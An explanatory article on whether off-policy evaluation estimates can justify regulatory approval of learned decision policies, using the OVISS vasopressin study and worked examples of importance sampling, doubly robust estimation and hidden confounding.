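# Can off-policy evaluation serve as regulatory evidence for AI decision policies?

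## The question, the data and the three assumptions

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a set of statistical methods that estimate how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made by other people or systems. A hospital can use it to estimate how patients would have fared if software had chosen their treatment. A bank can estimate what a new lending rule would have earned, and a grid operator can estimate whether a new controller would have prevented an outage. OPE is attractive because nobody has to put the new rule into use. But the estimate depends on assumptions about the old records, and a regulator cannot confirm all of them from the records alone.

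The question is whether such an estimate can justify approving a rule that software learned from clinical, power-grid or lending records, either in place of a prospective trial or alongside one. A prospective trial puts the rule into use and measures what happens, usually against a randomised comparison group.

### A rule for starting vasopressin

In septic shock, the body's response to an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises it. If the pressure stays low, they may add a second drug, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established when to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the answer from hospital records in the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that searches for the sequence of decisions with the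 highest total score.

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained their rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then evaluated it on the records of 628 more patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Every hour, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or not starting it. In the outside hospitals, it would have started the drug in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37). According to an OPE estimate, the rule outperformed the clinicians. No patient in the study received vasopressin on the rule's recommendation, and they wrote that bedside use would need randomised trials.

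### The terms

The state is what the record holds about a case at a given moment. In OVISS, that means fixed facts such as age and existing illnesses, plus 14 measurements that change from hour to hour. The action is the choice made each hour. The reward is a number that scores what follows, which OVISS calculated from death in hospital, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score and blood lactate. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards for one case. In OVISS, it is a single hospital stay divided into hours, ending when the patient recovers from shock or leaves intensive care, or after 120 hours.

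A policy is a rule that maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The behaviour policy is how people or software made decisions while the records were accumulating. In OVISS it is the combined habits of clinicians at 232 hospitals. Nobody wrote that policy down, so an analyst has to estimate it from the data. Matsson (2025) notes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that this is normal in medicine. The target policy is the new rule under evaluation.

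Policy value is the average outcome, on a stated scale, if the policy made all the decisions. For a policy π and trajectories of T steps,

V(π) = E_π[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T],

where R_t is the reward at step t and E_π is the average over the trajectories that would arise under π. Many studies shrink later rewards a little. OVISS used a factor of 0.99 per hour, so a reward that arrives a day later counts for about 79% as much.

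Averaging total reward across patients gives an estimate of the behaviour policy's value. No trajectories exist for the target policy, so OPE methods approximate them, either by giving extra weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the target policy or by modelling what would have followed each action.

The weights in the reward deserve a regulator's attention before the estimate does, because someone who rejects the weights has no reason to care about the estimate. The OVISS rule beat the clinicians by 31 points of composite reward (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), which do not translate directly into lives saved. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide that teaches clinicians to appraise such studies, report that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added one. The small rewards can recur hour after hour, and Murray and colleagues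 warn that they may add up to more than the penalty for dying.

### Why agreement with clinicians is a poor score

Counting how often a policy agrees with doctors does not show whether it would improve on their care, since a policy that always agreed would simply be current practice. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary medical community that prescribes statins by cholesterol level alone. Software that copied those doctors perfectly would take no account of whether their patients went on to have heart attacks. In OVISS, there were 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians started it at some point. The recommended and actual start times fell in the same hour for 338 of them (14%). The mismatch in the rest could equally be due to a bad rule or to clinicians starting vasopressin too late.

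A subtler method is to check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to follow the policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried this on 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They plotted the death rate against the gap between the dose a learned policy recommended and the dose the patient got. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but this is not strong evidence for the policy, because they got the same U-shaped curve for a policy that picked doses at random and for another that never treated anyone. For vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the results for the three policies were indistinguishable.

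This is because sicker patients receive bigger doses and die more often. Most of the doses the policies could choose were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the patients with a small gap were mainly those who had needed little treatment.

OVISS also reported lower odds of death among patients whose care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81). Unlike the U-shaped plots, it weighted the patients to correct for recorded differences between them. That makes it a better analysis, but how much better depends on whether the recorded differences were the ones that mattered.

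### Consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding

Consistency means that the action in the record is the action the policy would take. A common violation is a record that stores the doctor's order when the nurse gave the drug later or not at all. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) lists this among the errors that can arise before any learning begins.

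OVISS used the doses that patients actually received, which avoids that problem, but a milder form remains. The rule does not specify a dose, so "start vasopressin" covers every possible one. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) explains that when one label covers several versions of a treatment, the estimate is an average over those versions. A hospital that dosed differently would be running a somewhat different policy under the same name. Stricter statements of the assumption, such as the one in *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models*, also require that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes and that taking part in a study does not itself change results.

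Overlap means that, in similar cases, the behaviour policy sometimes took each action the target policy would take. Doctors violate it whenever they follow a firm contraindication. If people with a certain condition never get a drug, the records contain no information on how it affects them. Igelström and colleagues distinguish this structural gap from a chance gap, in which a combination of condition and treatment is possible but happens to be missing from the sample. More data can fill only the chance gap.

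Learning software can end up favouring actions for which evidence is missing. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy that recommended minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were hardly any untreated patients to show that doing nothing was worse. They advise staying close to what doctors already do, since "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) adds that any estimated policy value should come with a description of the cases the estimate covers.

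No unmeasured confounding means that nothing absent from the record influenced both the decision and the outcome. In medicine, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), this requires the data to capture everything clinicians use to choose a treatment. The OVISS data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors controlled it. Draining an abscess, for example, improves a patient's chances and may also lead the intensive-care doctor to hold off on vasopressin, but the analyst cannot see that the abscess was drained.

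When decisions are made in sequence, the condition has to hold at every step, which in OVISS means every hour. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) states that observational data almost always violate it when the behaviour policy is unknown.

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. An analyst can examine overlap by counting similar cases, though Matsson points out that its true extent remains uncertain when the behaviour policy is estimated. A hospital can check consistency, at least partly, by tracking how orders become treatments. The data cannot be used to test for hidden confounding. Weisenthal gives the example of a statin study that lacks patients' socioeconomic status. Its answer would be wrong, and nothing in the dataset would reveal the error, however many patients it included. A regulator who accepts that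 there is no hidden confounding is therefore relying on an argument about how clinicians work.

That argument is unnecessary when software picks among actions at random, with probabilities its designers chose, because no unrecorded factor can then have influenced the choice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) bases its analysis of recommendation systems on data of this kind, but the treatments in intensive-care records were not assigned this way.

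### Why developers want the estimate to count

Matsson notes that randomised trials of treatments are often prohibitively expensive and slow. Decker and Serpa (2025), in *Bringing credibility to observational research in critical care*, add that trials are often impractical or unethical, and that recent critical care trials have frequently found no benefit or reported results that later studies did not confirm. One leading explanation is that the patients who enrol differ from those who would benefit most.

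There are also too many candidate policies to compare in a trial. With 120 hourly decisions, there are 121 possible timings for vasopressin, counting "never", even if the rule ignores the patient's condition. A four-arm trial compares only four strategies. Kalimouttou and colleagues give this as a reason to learn from records first.

Some experiments cannot be run. Researchers cannot randomise people to smoke, to use Weisenthal's example, and no grid operator will black out a region to test a controller. Gottesman and colleagues also see an ethical problem in leaving data unused when it could improve care.

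These are good reasons to do OPE, but weaker reasons to accept it in place of a trial that could go ahead. Vasopressin timing could be tested in a trial, since clinicians already vary widely in when they start the drug, and the rule's developers are asking for one.

### What a regulator might use it for

"Regulatory evidence" covers several decisions, and a mistake costs far more in some than in others. Zhao proposes that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and how irreversible the policy's actions are. Five decisions are worth keeping apart:

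1. Letting a trial begin. The estimate only has to help choose which policies deserve testing, and the trial can then expose a bad choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes this use, with OPE ranking a set of candidate policies before an experiment starts. Murray and colleagues regard OPE as necessary and appropriate for generating hypotheses, and as no replacement for prospective testing.
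2. Approving use with human review. Clinicians will accept some recommendations, delay or alter others, and ignore the rest. As Zhao observes, the policy in operation is then a joint product of software and staff. An OPE estimate that assumes perfect obedience describes a different policy.
3. Approving autonomous use. Here the software really does make all the decisions, so the definition of policy value fits best. But there is also nobody at hand to catch a recommendation that the estimate got wrong.
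4. Approving an update. A new version often resembles the old one, which helps overlap. If the old version acted autonomously and its developers logged its inputs and probabilities, the behaviour policy is known as well. If it always chose the same action in the same state, though, the logs contain no evidence on exactly the cases where the new version differs.
5. Monitoring after launch. The records now come from the approved policy, so its average outcome is easy to compute. OPE becomes useful for the comparison, in estimating what the previous practice would have achieved with the same patients. Zhao warns that populations, workflows and standards of care all shift after deployment, so an estimate from before launch goes stale.

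### Hospitals, lenders and grids

Which assumptions fail differs across the three sectors. Doctors disagree, so hospital records usually contain some variety in treatment decisions for OPE to compare. The weak point in hospitals is confounding, because clinicians act on things they see at the bedside and may never write down.

An automated lender is nearly the reverse case. Its software decides from inputs the lender can store, so its decisions should have fewer hidden reasons. This still needs checking, because *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* notes that automated policies at technology firms depend on features the firms do not log. Overlap is the larger problem, because a lender with a fixed cut-off never sees a rejected applicant repay or default. Its records therefore cannot show how a more generous policy would perform for applicants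 below the cut-off.

Unlike hospitals and banks, grid operators have physical models that can calculate how power flows will respond to an action nobody has tried. But they have few records of emergencies, when a bad controller would do the most damage. The evidence for those cases has to come largely from the models, and a regulator has to decide how far to trust them under conditions the grid has rarely experienced.

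## How the estimators work and when they lose precision

An off-policy estimate can be too imprecise to use even when consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding all hold. Each additional decision in a case is another chance for the recorded treatment to differ from what the new policy would have chosen. After ten or twenty decisions, only a few recorded cases may match the new policy's choices throughout.

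### Importance sampling

Suppose clinicians gave a drug to one in four patients of a certain type, and the target policy would give it to every patient of that type. Importance sampling ignores the untreated patients and counts each treated patient four times to make up for them.

The same idea extends to a sequence of decisions. Write π for the target policy, b for the behaviour policy, and S_t, A_t and R_t for the state, action and reward at step t. The probability of a particular trajectory under the target policy is

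p_π = P(S₁) · π(A₁|S₁) · P(S₂|S₁,A₁) · π(A₂|S₂) · …

The P factors describe which patients arrive and how they respond to treatment, which nobody knows. The probability under the behaviour policy, p_b, contains the same P factors, with b in place of π. Policy value is the sum of each trajectory's total reward, G, times its probability p_π. Multiplying and dividing by p_b turns that sum into an average over trajectories of the kind already on record:

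V(π) = Σ p_π G = Σ p_b (p_π / p_b) G = E_b[w G].

The unknown P factors cancel in the ratio, so the weight w depends only on the two policies:

w = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T, where ρ_t = π(A_t|S_t) / b(A_t|S_t).

With n recorded trajectories, the estimate is

V̂_IS = (1/n) Σ_i w_i G_i.

An analyst therefore needs only the probability that each policy would have taken each recorded action, not a model of the disease. If those probabilities are right and overlap holds, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many datasets would equal the true value, although the estimate from any single dataset can still be far off.

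### A thousand patients and ten decisions

Most learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend one action in each state. The weight is then zero for any patient whose treatment departed from the policy even once.

Suppose 1,000 patients each face ten decisions, and clinicians match the target policy 80% of the time, independently at each decision. Only 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of the patients match all ten times, which leaves about 107. If 30% of them die, the 95% interval is plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 107), or roughly 9 percentage points. That is too wide to tell whether a policy that appears to lower mortality from 33% to 30% actually raises it. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 8,300 patients at 80% agreement and more than 900,000 at 50%.

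| Agreement at each decision | Usable patients out of 1,000, ten decisions | 95% interval at 30% mortality | Usable patients, twenty decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 599 | ± 4 points | 358 |
| 90% | 349 | ± 5 points | 122 |
| 80% | 107 | ± 9 points | 12 |
| 70% | 28 | ± 17 points | fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 1 | none | fewer than 1 |

Stays in the OVISS vasopressin study included up to 120 hourly decisions. At that length, clinicians would have to match the policy on 98% of decisions for even a tenth of the patients to remain usable.

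### Effective sample size

In the example, every usable patient has the same weight, so counting them is enough. Usually the weights differ, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. Effective sample size allows for this:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

When all the non-zero weights are equal, the formula gives the number of patients with non-zero weights. If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, it gives 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the tenth patient's outcome.

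Gottesman and colleagues used the simple count in their sepsis study and found that an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The formula would give at most 25, and less if the weights were unequal. At the cohort's 21% mortality, 25 patients would give a confidence interval of about plus or minus 16 percentage points. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action left only 167 patients. The patients who remained under the learned policy also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 for the whole cohort, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the clinicians' actions to differ from the policy's.

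A regulator should ask for this number and the distribution of the weights before looking at the policy value, because an application that reports 3,855 patients may effectively rely on data from only 25.

### Per-decision and weighted versions

A reward at hour three cannot depend on a decision made at hour nine. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

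V̂_PD = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_t) R_t.

Per-decision importance sampling needs the same inputs as basic importance sampling and is also unbiased, but it has lower variance when rewards arrive throughout a hospital stay, as they might in glucose control. When the only reward is survival at the end of the stay, the two formulas are the same, so the variance is no lower.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights in place of the number of patients:

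V̂_W = Σ_i w_i G_i / Σ_i w_i.

In the 1,000-patient example, each usable patient has a weight of 9.3. If 120 patients match the policy instead of 107, basic importance sampling gives death and survival rates that add up to 112%. With weighted importance sampling, the rates always add up to 100%, and the estimate always lies between the worst and best recorded outcomes. Gottesman and colleagues found that their basic estimates fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of -100 to 100, while the weighted ones looked realistic. They warn that such extreme basic estimates are also a reason to distrust the weighted ones.

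The weighted estimator is biased in small samples. Its numerator and denominator both depend on which patients happened to be in the data, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. In the extreme case, where only one patient has a nonzero weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome, whatever the target policy was. With few patients, the estimate leans towards the value of existing practice. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes the weighted estimator as biased but consistent, meaning that the error disappears as the data grow. It also reports that people consider the per-decision form of this estimator the most practical of the importance sampling estimators.

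### How never treating anyone can score well

Gottesman and colleagues used weighted per-decision importance sampling to evaluate four policies, and the one that never gave fluids or vasopressors scored best. The learned policy, the physicians' policy and a policy that acted at random scored lower.

For example, a hypothetical hospital has 800 mildly ill patients and 200 critically ill ones. Doctors leave half of the mildly ill untreated, and 5% of those die. Each critically ill patient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being left untreated, so about four datasets out of five contain no untreated critical patients. In those datasets, the weighted estimate of mortality under "never treat" is 5%, based only on the 400 untreated mildly ill patients. If one untreated critical patient does appear and dies, the estimate jumps to 58%, because that patient has a weight of 1,000 and each untreated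 mildly ill patient has a weight of 2.

The error in unweighted importance sampling depends on how the reward is scored, because the missing critical patients contribute zero. When the score counts survivors, zero is the worst result and estimated survival is 76%, but when it counts deaths, zero is the best result and the same records give an estimated mortality of 4%.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, describe the second problem in their sepsis work. Most of the negative rewards in their data came from patients who died. If a policy withheld treatment from critical patients, the estimator would give the trajectories of those who died weights near zero, so the penalties would nearly vanish from the estimate and the policy would look good. They put their OPE results in a supplement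 and did not claim that their policy would do better than clinicians.

This fault is easy to trigger, so a developer can easily test for it by running the same estimator on a policy that never treats and on one that acts at random. If either scores well, the learned policy's good score is weak evidence that the policy works.

### When the behaviour policy is itself an estimate

So far the example has used the true probability of each clinician's choice. An analyst working from hospital records has to estimate that probability, and the errors multiply just as the ratios do. If clinicians chose the matching action 80% of the time and the model estimates 75%, the weight after ten decisions is 17.8 instead of 9.3. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that is the same for everyone, but not one that is larger for sicker patients, whose treatment is often the hardest to predict.

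The estimated probabilities also depend on how the analyst summarises the patient's history. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy from them. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies chose the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. The estimated value of a policy is also sensitive to the clustering, because the clusters determine which cases count as similar.

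Matsson compared, across four clinical tasks, ways of summarising patient history in models of clinicians' behaviour. Simple models that used the latest measurements and a few aggregates of earlier history performed about as well as opaque ones. This helps with review because a clinician can read a simple model and object that it leaves out something doctors act on.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Estimators that model outcomes do not need the weights. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced one such estimator, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). It learns a function Q(s, a), which gives the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the target policy.

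It does so by repeated regression. Each recorded step supplies a state S, an action A, a reward R and the next state S′. In every round, the analyst fits a new function to the targets that the previous round's function implies:

Q_new = the function f that minimises Σ [f(S, A) − (R + Q_old(S′, π(S′)))]².

If Q_old starts at zero, the first round fits Q to the immediate reward. The second fits it to the immediate reward plus the next one under the target policy, and each later round adds the reward from one more step. Discounting multiplies Q_old by a factor below one. The policy's estimated value is the average of the final Q over patients' starting states, using the action the target policy would choose in each.

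FQE uses every recorded step, including those from patients whose treatment later departed from the policy, and it does not need the behaviour policy. It requires a family of functions that can represent the true Q, and enough data near the actions the policy would choose. Where those actions are missing, the regression extrapolates a value from other cases. Repeating the regression can then carry any error in that value back to earlier steps.

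Errors of this kind do not widen the interval. Jiang and Li point out that the data generally cannot show how far a family of functions is from the truth, so the bias of a regression estimate is hard to quantify. Gottesman and colleagues saw an example with a related method, in which they fitted a model of how patients' states change. On their scale, current practice scored about 30, and saving every patient without shortening their stays would have scored about 50. The model's estimates for the learned policy were about 70, with little spread, but to reach that score the policy would have had to prevent all deaths and cut the average stay by more than half.

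### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator starts from an outcome model and uses importance weights to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. Working backwards from the last step of each trajectory, and leaving out discounting, it computes

D = V̂(S) + ρ [R + D′ − Q̂(S, A)].

Q̂ is the modelled future reward for an action, V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the actions the target policy would take, and D′ is the value of D at the next step (zero after the last). The estimate is the average of D at the first step. The bracketed term is the difference between the outcome and the model's prediction for the action actually taken.

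In a single-decision example of the correction, clinicians treat one patient in four, and the target policy treats everyone. Treated patients survive 60% of the time, but the model predicts 70%. Untreated patients contribute the model's 0.70 to the estimate. Treated patients contribute an average of 0.70 + 4 × (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.30. The estimate is therefore 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, which is the true value.

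When the behaviour policy is known, a doubly robust estimate is unbiased however poor the outcome model is, and a good model reduces the variance. When the behaviour policy has to be estimated, the estimate converges on the truth if either the weights or the outcome model are correctly specified. It may not converge if both are wrong, which is a real possibility when both are estimated from the same incomplete record. Large weights can still make the estimate erratic. In the sepsis data, a weighted doubly robust estimate suggested that the learned policy outperformed the physicians. Gottesman and colleagues attribute part of this apparent advantage to optimistic bias from the outcome model, and the advantage disappeared with weighted importance sampling alone.

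Thomas and Brunskill extended the method in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, and the new version often had a far smaller error in their experiments.

Jiang and Li add the condition that the records used for the final estimate must not have been used to train either the target policy or the outcome model. A regulator can check this. The condition on the policy also applies to importance sampling. Without it, the estimate overstates the value of a policy that has fitted chance patterns in the evaluation data.

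### How fast variance grows, and what no estimator can avoid

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, worked out the growth exactly for a simple case. An agent moves around a circle of positions. The behaviour policy steps clockwise with probability q, and the target policy does so with probability 1 − q. After T steps, the variance of the importance weight is

Aᵀ − 1, where A = [q³ + (1 − q)³] / [q(1 − q)].

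With q at 0.6, the two policies are fairly similar, and A is 1.17. After ten steps the variance is 3.7, so 1,000 trajectories would have an effective sample size of about 214. After 100 steps the variance is about five million, and the effective sample size falls below one. Liu and colleagues show that the error of weighted importance sampling also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Their remedy is to weight single steps instead of whole trajectories. Each step's weight is the ratio ρ for that action, multiplied by how often the target policy would visit that state relative to the behaviour policy. On the circle, both policies visit every position equally often, so the weight is always 1.5 or 0.67, however long the trajectory. In a hospital, nobody knows how often a new policy would bring patients into each state, so an analyst has to estimate it. The method also requires the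 state to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next, and hourly measurements may not capture all of that.

Without such an assumption, there is a floor under the variance. Jiang and Li proved that, for any unbiased estimator,

variance ≥ (1/n) Σ_t E_b[W_t² σ_t²].

W_t is the product of the ratios for all decisions before step t, and σ_t² is the variance in the patient's expected outcome that comes from not knowing what the state at step t will be. The sum includes a last step at which the outcome becomes known. The result applies when states and actions are discrete and the reward comes only at the end. It does not assume that the latest measurements summarise the patient's history. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect outcome model reaches the floor exactly.

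The formula's floor for the 1,000 patients depends on when the outcome becomes predictable. If nothing during the stay predicts who will die, all the uncertainty resolves after the tenth decision, when the weights are largest. The floor is then plus or minus 9 points, the same as from counting the 107 matching patients. If the patient's condition on arrival settles the outcome, the floor is about 3 points. Better modelling can therefore recover a lot of precision if early measurements help predict the outcome, but almost none otherwise.

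An estimator can get below the floor by relying on assumptions about the form of Q, as FQE does. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) examines how much such assumptions help when Q is an exact weighted sum of d known features for every possible policy and the data cover those features as evenly as is mathematically possible. Under these conditions, ordinary regression works well for a single decision, but there is a case with H decisions in a row where any method needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples. With 20 features and ten decisions, that is about ten billion samples.

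In their construction, the target policy passes through states that never appear in the data. Each missing state's features are a combination of the features of recorded states, so in principle its value can be inferred. But each inference multiplies the error by √(d/2), and the next step builds on the result. A check of feature coverage alone would not detect this problem.

This worst case shows that a good model family and well-spread features are not enough for a guarantee, but it does not mean that FQE fails on a typical hospital dataset. Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that do provide a guarantee. The first is that the target policy leads to situations close to those on record. The second, policy completeness, is that the model family can exactly represent the target in each round of regression, whatever function the previous round produced. An analyst can gather evidence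 on the first condition by comparing the policies. The second depends on unknown patient dynamics, so a regulator would largely have to take it on trust.

### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

A regulator may care less about the best estimate of a policy's performance than about a lower bound that its performance is very unlikely to fall below. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) set out to calculate such a bound using importance sampling.

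Standard guarantees can be very loose because they depend on the largest value a weighted outcome could take. In a test on a simulated car climbing a hill, with 20 decisions per trajectory, that value was over a billion, although the largest observed in 100,000 trajectories was about 316. Outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the importance sampling estimate was 0.191, but Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound, guaranteed only that the true value was above minus 5.8 million.

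Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted outcome at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With Y_i for the capped values, Ȳ for their mean and s² for their variance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

V(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

They choose c using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. In the hill-climbing test, the 95% bound was 0.154, close enough to the estimate to be useful.

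Reaching that result took 100,000 trajectories. A second test used a simulator built from the records of a large company's website to compare two rules for choosing advertisements. The new rule raised the click rate from about 0.38% to 0.43% per visit. It took two million trajectories of 20 decisions each to show with 95% confidence that the new rule was any improvement. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could supply that much data. OVISS, by comparison, had 10,217 patients from outside hospitals.

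For the 1,000 patients with 80% agreement, suppose that 70% survive under the policy and the data reflect this exactly. The conventional interval runs from about 61% to 79%, but the bound guarantees only that survival exceeds 41%. Jiang and Li observe that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. Those approximations are least reliable when a few large weights dominate, which is when a regulator most needs the guarantee.

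The method is attractive for safety because its bound remains valid even if the target policy takes actions that never appear in the records. Missing outcomes count as zero, the worst possible score, so missing patients cannot raise the score of a policy such as "never treat". But the proof requires the true behaviour probabilities, which hospitals do not have. It also covers only sampling error, so hidden confounding can still make the bound wrong. The stated confidence applies to one policy tested once, so a developer who tests many candidates and submits the best has a higher chance of a false pass.

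In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned the idea into a rule for choosing policies. The user sets a minimum performance and a tolerable error rate, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most that rate. A regulator could set both numbers in advance, as it would for a trial.

### Attempts to repair poor overlap

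The simplest way to regain precision is to evaluate a policy closer to existing practice. Jiang and Li do this in their experiments by blending the target policy with the behaviour policy. In the 1,000-patient example, choosing between the two at random with equal probability at each decision raises the effective sample size from 107 to about 545. But the estimate then applies to the blend, so it would be a mistake to approve the original policy on that basis. Restricting a policy to actions that clinicians already often take has a similar effect.

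*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) describes another approach, which is to annotate each recorded decision with predictions of what would have followed a different action. If a patient received 20 units of potassium, an expert might predict the result of giving 40. The estimator then gives weight to both the recorded and predicted outcomes. Expert time is expensive, which limits how many annotations a study can afford.

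In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate the annotations. Their data came from the records of hospital patients outside intensive care who received potassium or concentrated saline through a drip. Given a summary of the patient's condition and guidance from a clinical reference work, a model predicted the blood level three hours after a different dose. A fixed formula converted this level into a reward, which was highest within the normal range. Mandyam and colleagues then fitted an outcome model to the real and synthetic data together.

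To check the estimates against a known answer, the researchers divided the patients into two groups and used data from one to predict the average reward in the other. When they used low-dose patients to predict results for high-dose patients, overlap was poor and the annotations helped most, reducing the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the groups were women and men, whose treatment was nearly the same, there was little error to remove, and annotations from some models brought no meaningful improvement. The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, and pooling the predictions of two language models did no better than using the best one.

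These results show that outside knowledge can fill a gap in the records when the question is narrow. Each case involved one decision and one laboratory value a few hours later, for treatments with well-understood effects. Predicting whether a patient in septic shock would survive a different sequence of hourly doses is much harder. Mandyam and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual predictions only for doses that patients had received, because the records don't include outcomes for doses they didn't receive. The five language models they used date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may predict better.

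When an action has few recorded cases, synthetic annotations make the estimate of policy value depend mostly on the language model's predictions about the treatment. More annotations narrow the statistical interval without adding patients, so a regulator would need the effective sample size of the real records alone and separate evidence that the model's predictions are accurate for the doses in question.

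## What hidden confounding does to an estimate

If something missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome, an off-policy estimate is biased, and adding more records narrows its confidence interval without removing the bias.

### A drug that does nothing

Suppose 1,000 patients enter a hospital, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill, and the record omits severity. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the mildly ill ones. The drug has no effect, and 40% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the mildly ill ones die with or without it.

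| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 | 50 | 20 |
| Mild | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| What the record shows | 500 | 185 (37%) | 500 | 65 (13%) |

The same records can be used to evaluate the policy "never treat". Half the patients did not get the drug, so importance sampling gives each of them a weight of 2 and estimates mortality under the policy at 13%. Actual mortality was 25%, so the policy appears to prevent almost half the deaths, although it would prevent none.

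The usual warning signs are absent. There is only one decision, the weights are all equal, and the effective sample size is 500 with 1,000 patients. The 95% interval narrows from about plus or minus 3 points with 1,000 patients to 0.1 points with a million, but it stays centred on 13%. If the record included severity, the weights would be 10 for an untreated severe patient and 1.11 for an untreated mild one, and the estimate would be 25%.

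Changing the estimator does not remove the bias. Fitted Q-evaluation learns the average outcome of untreated patients, which is 13%. The doubly robust estimator starts from that 13%, and its correction is zero. A developer could report that three methods agree, but the same confounder is missing from the data used by all three. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) notes this limitation in its own comparison of methods on software data. Every method it tested required that there be no hidden confounding, and an unobserved feature could explain one of the failures.

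### Different worlds, identical records

The same table of deaths could have come from a hospital where doctors ignore severity and toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the drug raises mortality from 13% to 37%. "Never treat" really would cut mortality to 13% there. The table could also have come from a third hospital, where the drug saves lives and half of the patients who got it would have died without it. In that hospital, "never treat" would raise mortality to 31.5%.

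All three hospitals have 185 deaths among 500 treated patients and 65 among 500 untreated ones. No analysis of these records can distinguish the hospitals, however many patients the records cover. In statistical terms, the policy value is not identified.

Without any assumption about how doctors chose whom to treat, mortality under "never treat" could be anywhere from 6.5% to 56.5%, because anywhere from none to all of the 500 treated patients might have died without the drug. The width of that range, 50 points, equals the share of patients whose treatment the policy would change. The range always includes current mortality, because the drug may have had no effect, so it can never show that the policy is an improvement.

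Longer sequences of decisions make the gap larger. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) consider a sequence of H decisions, each followed by a reward between 0 and 1. They construct two worlds with identical records in which the value of the same policy differs by 2εH, where ε measures how strongly the hidden factor influenced the recorded decisions. As ε approaches one half, the difference approaches H, the full range of possible values.

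In that construction the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, like an accident in the middle of treatment. Kausik and colleagues prove that when a hidden factor persists, as an unrecorded genetic condition does, fitted Q-evaluation can be badly wrong even if clinicians ignored the factor. This is because the recorded state no longer captures everything that affects what happens next. But a factor that stays fixed throughout also affects the whole trajectory. They give an algorithm that groups patients by these effects and can recover the policy value if the groups evolve differently enough to separate.

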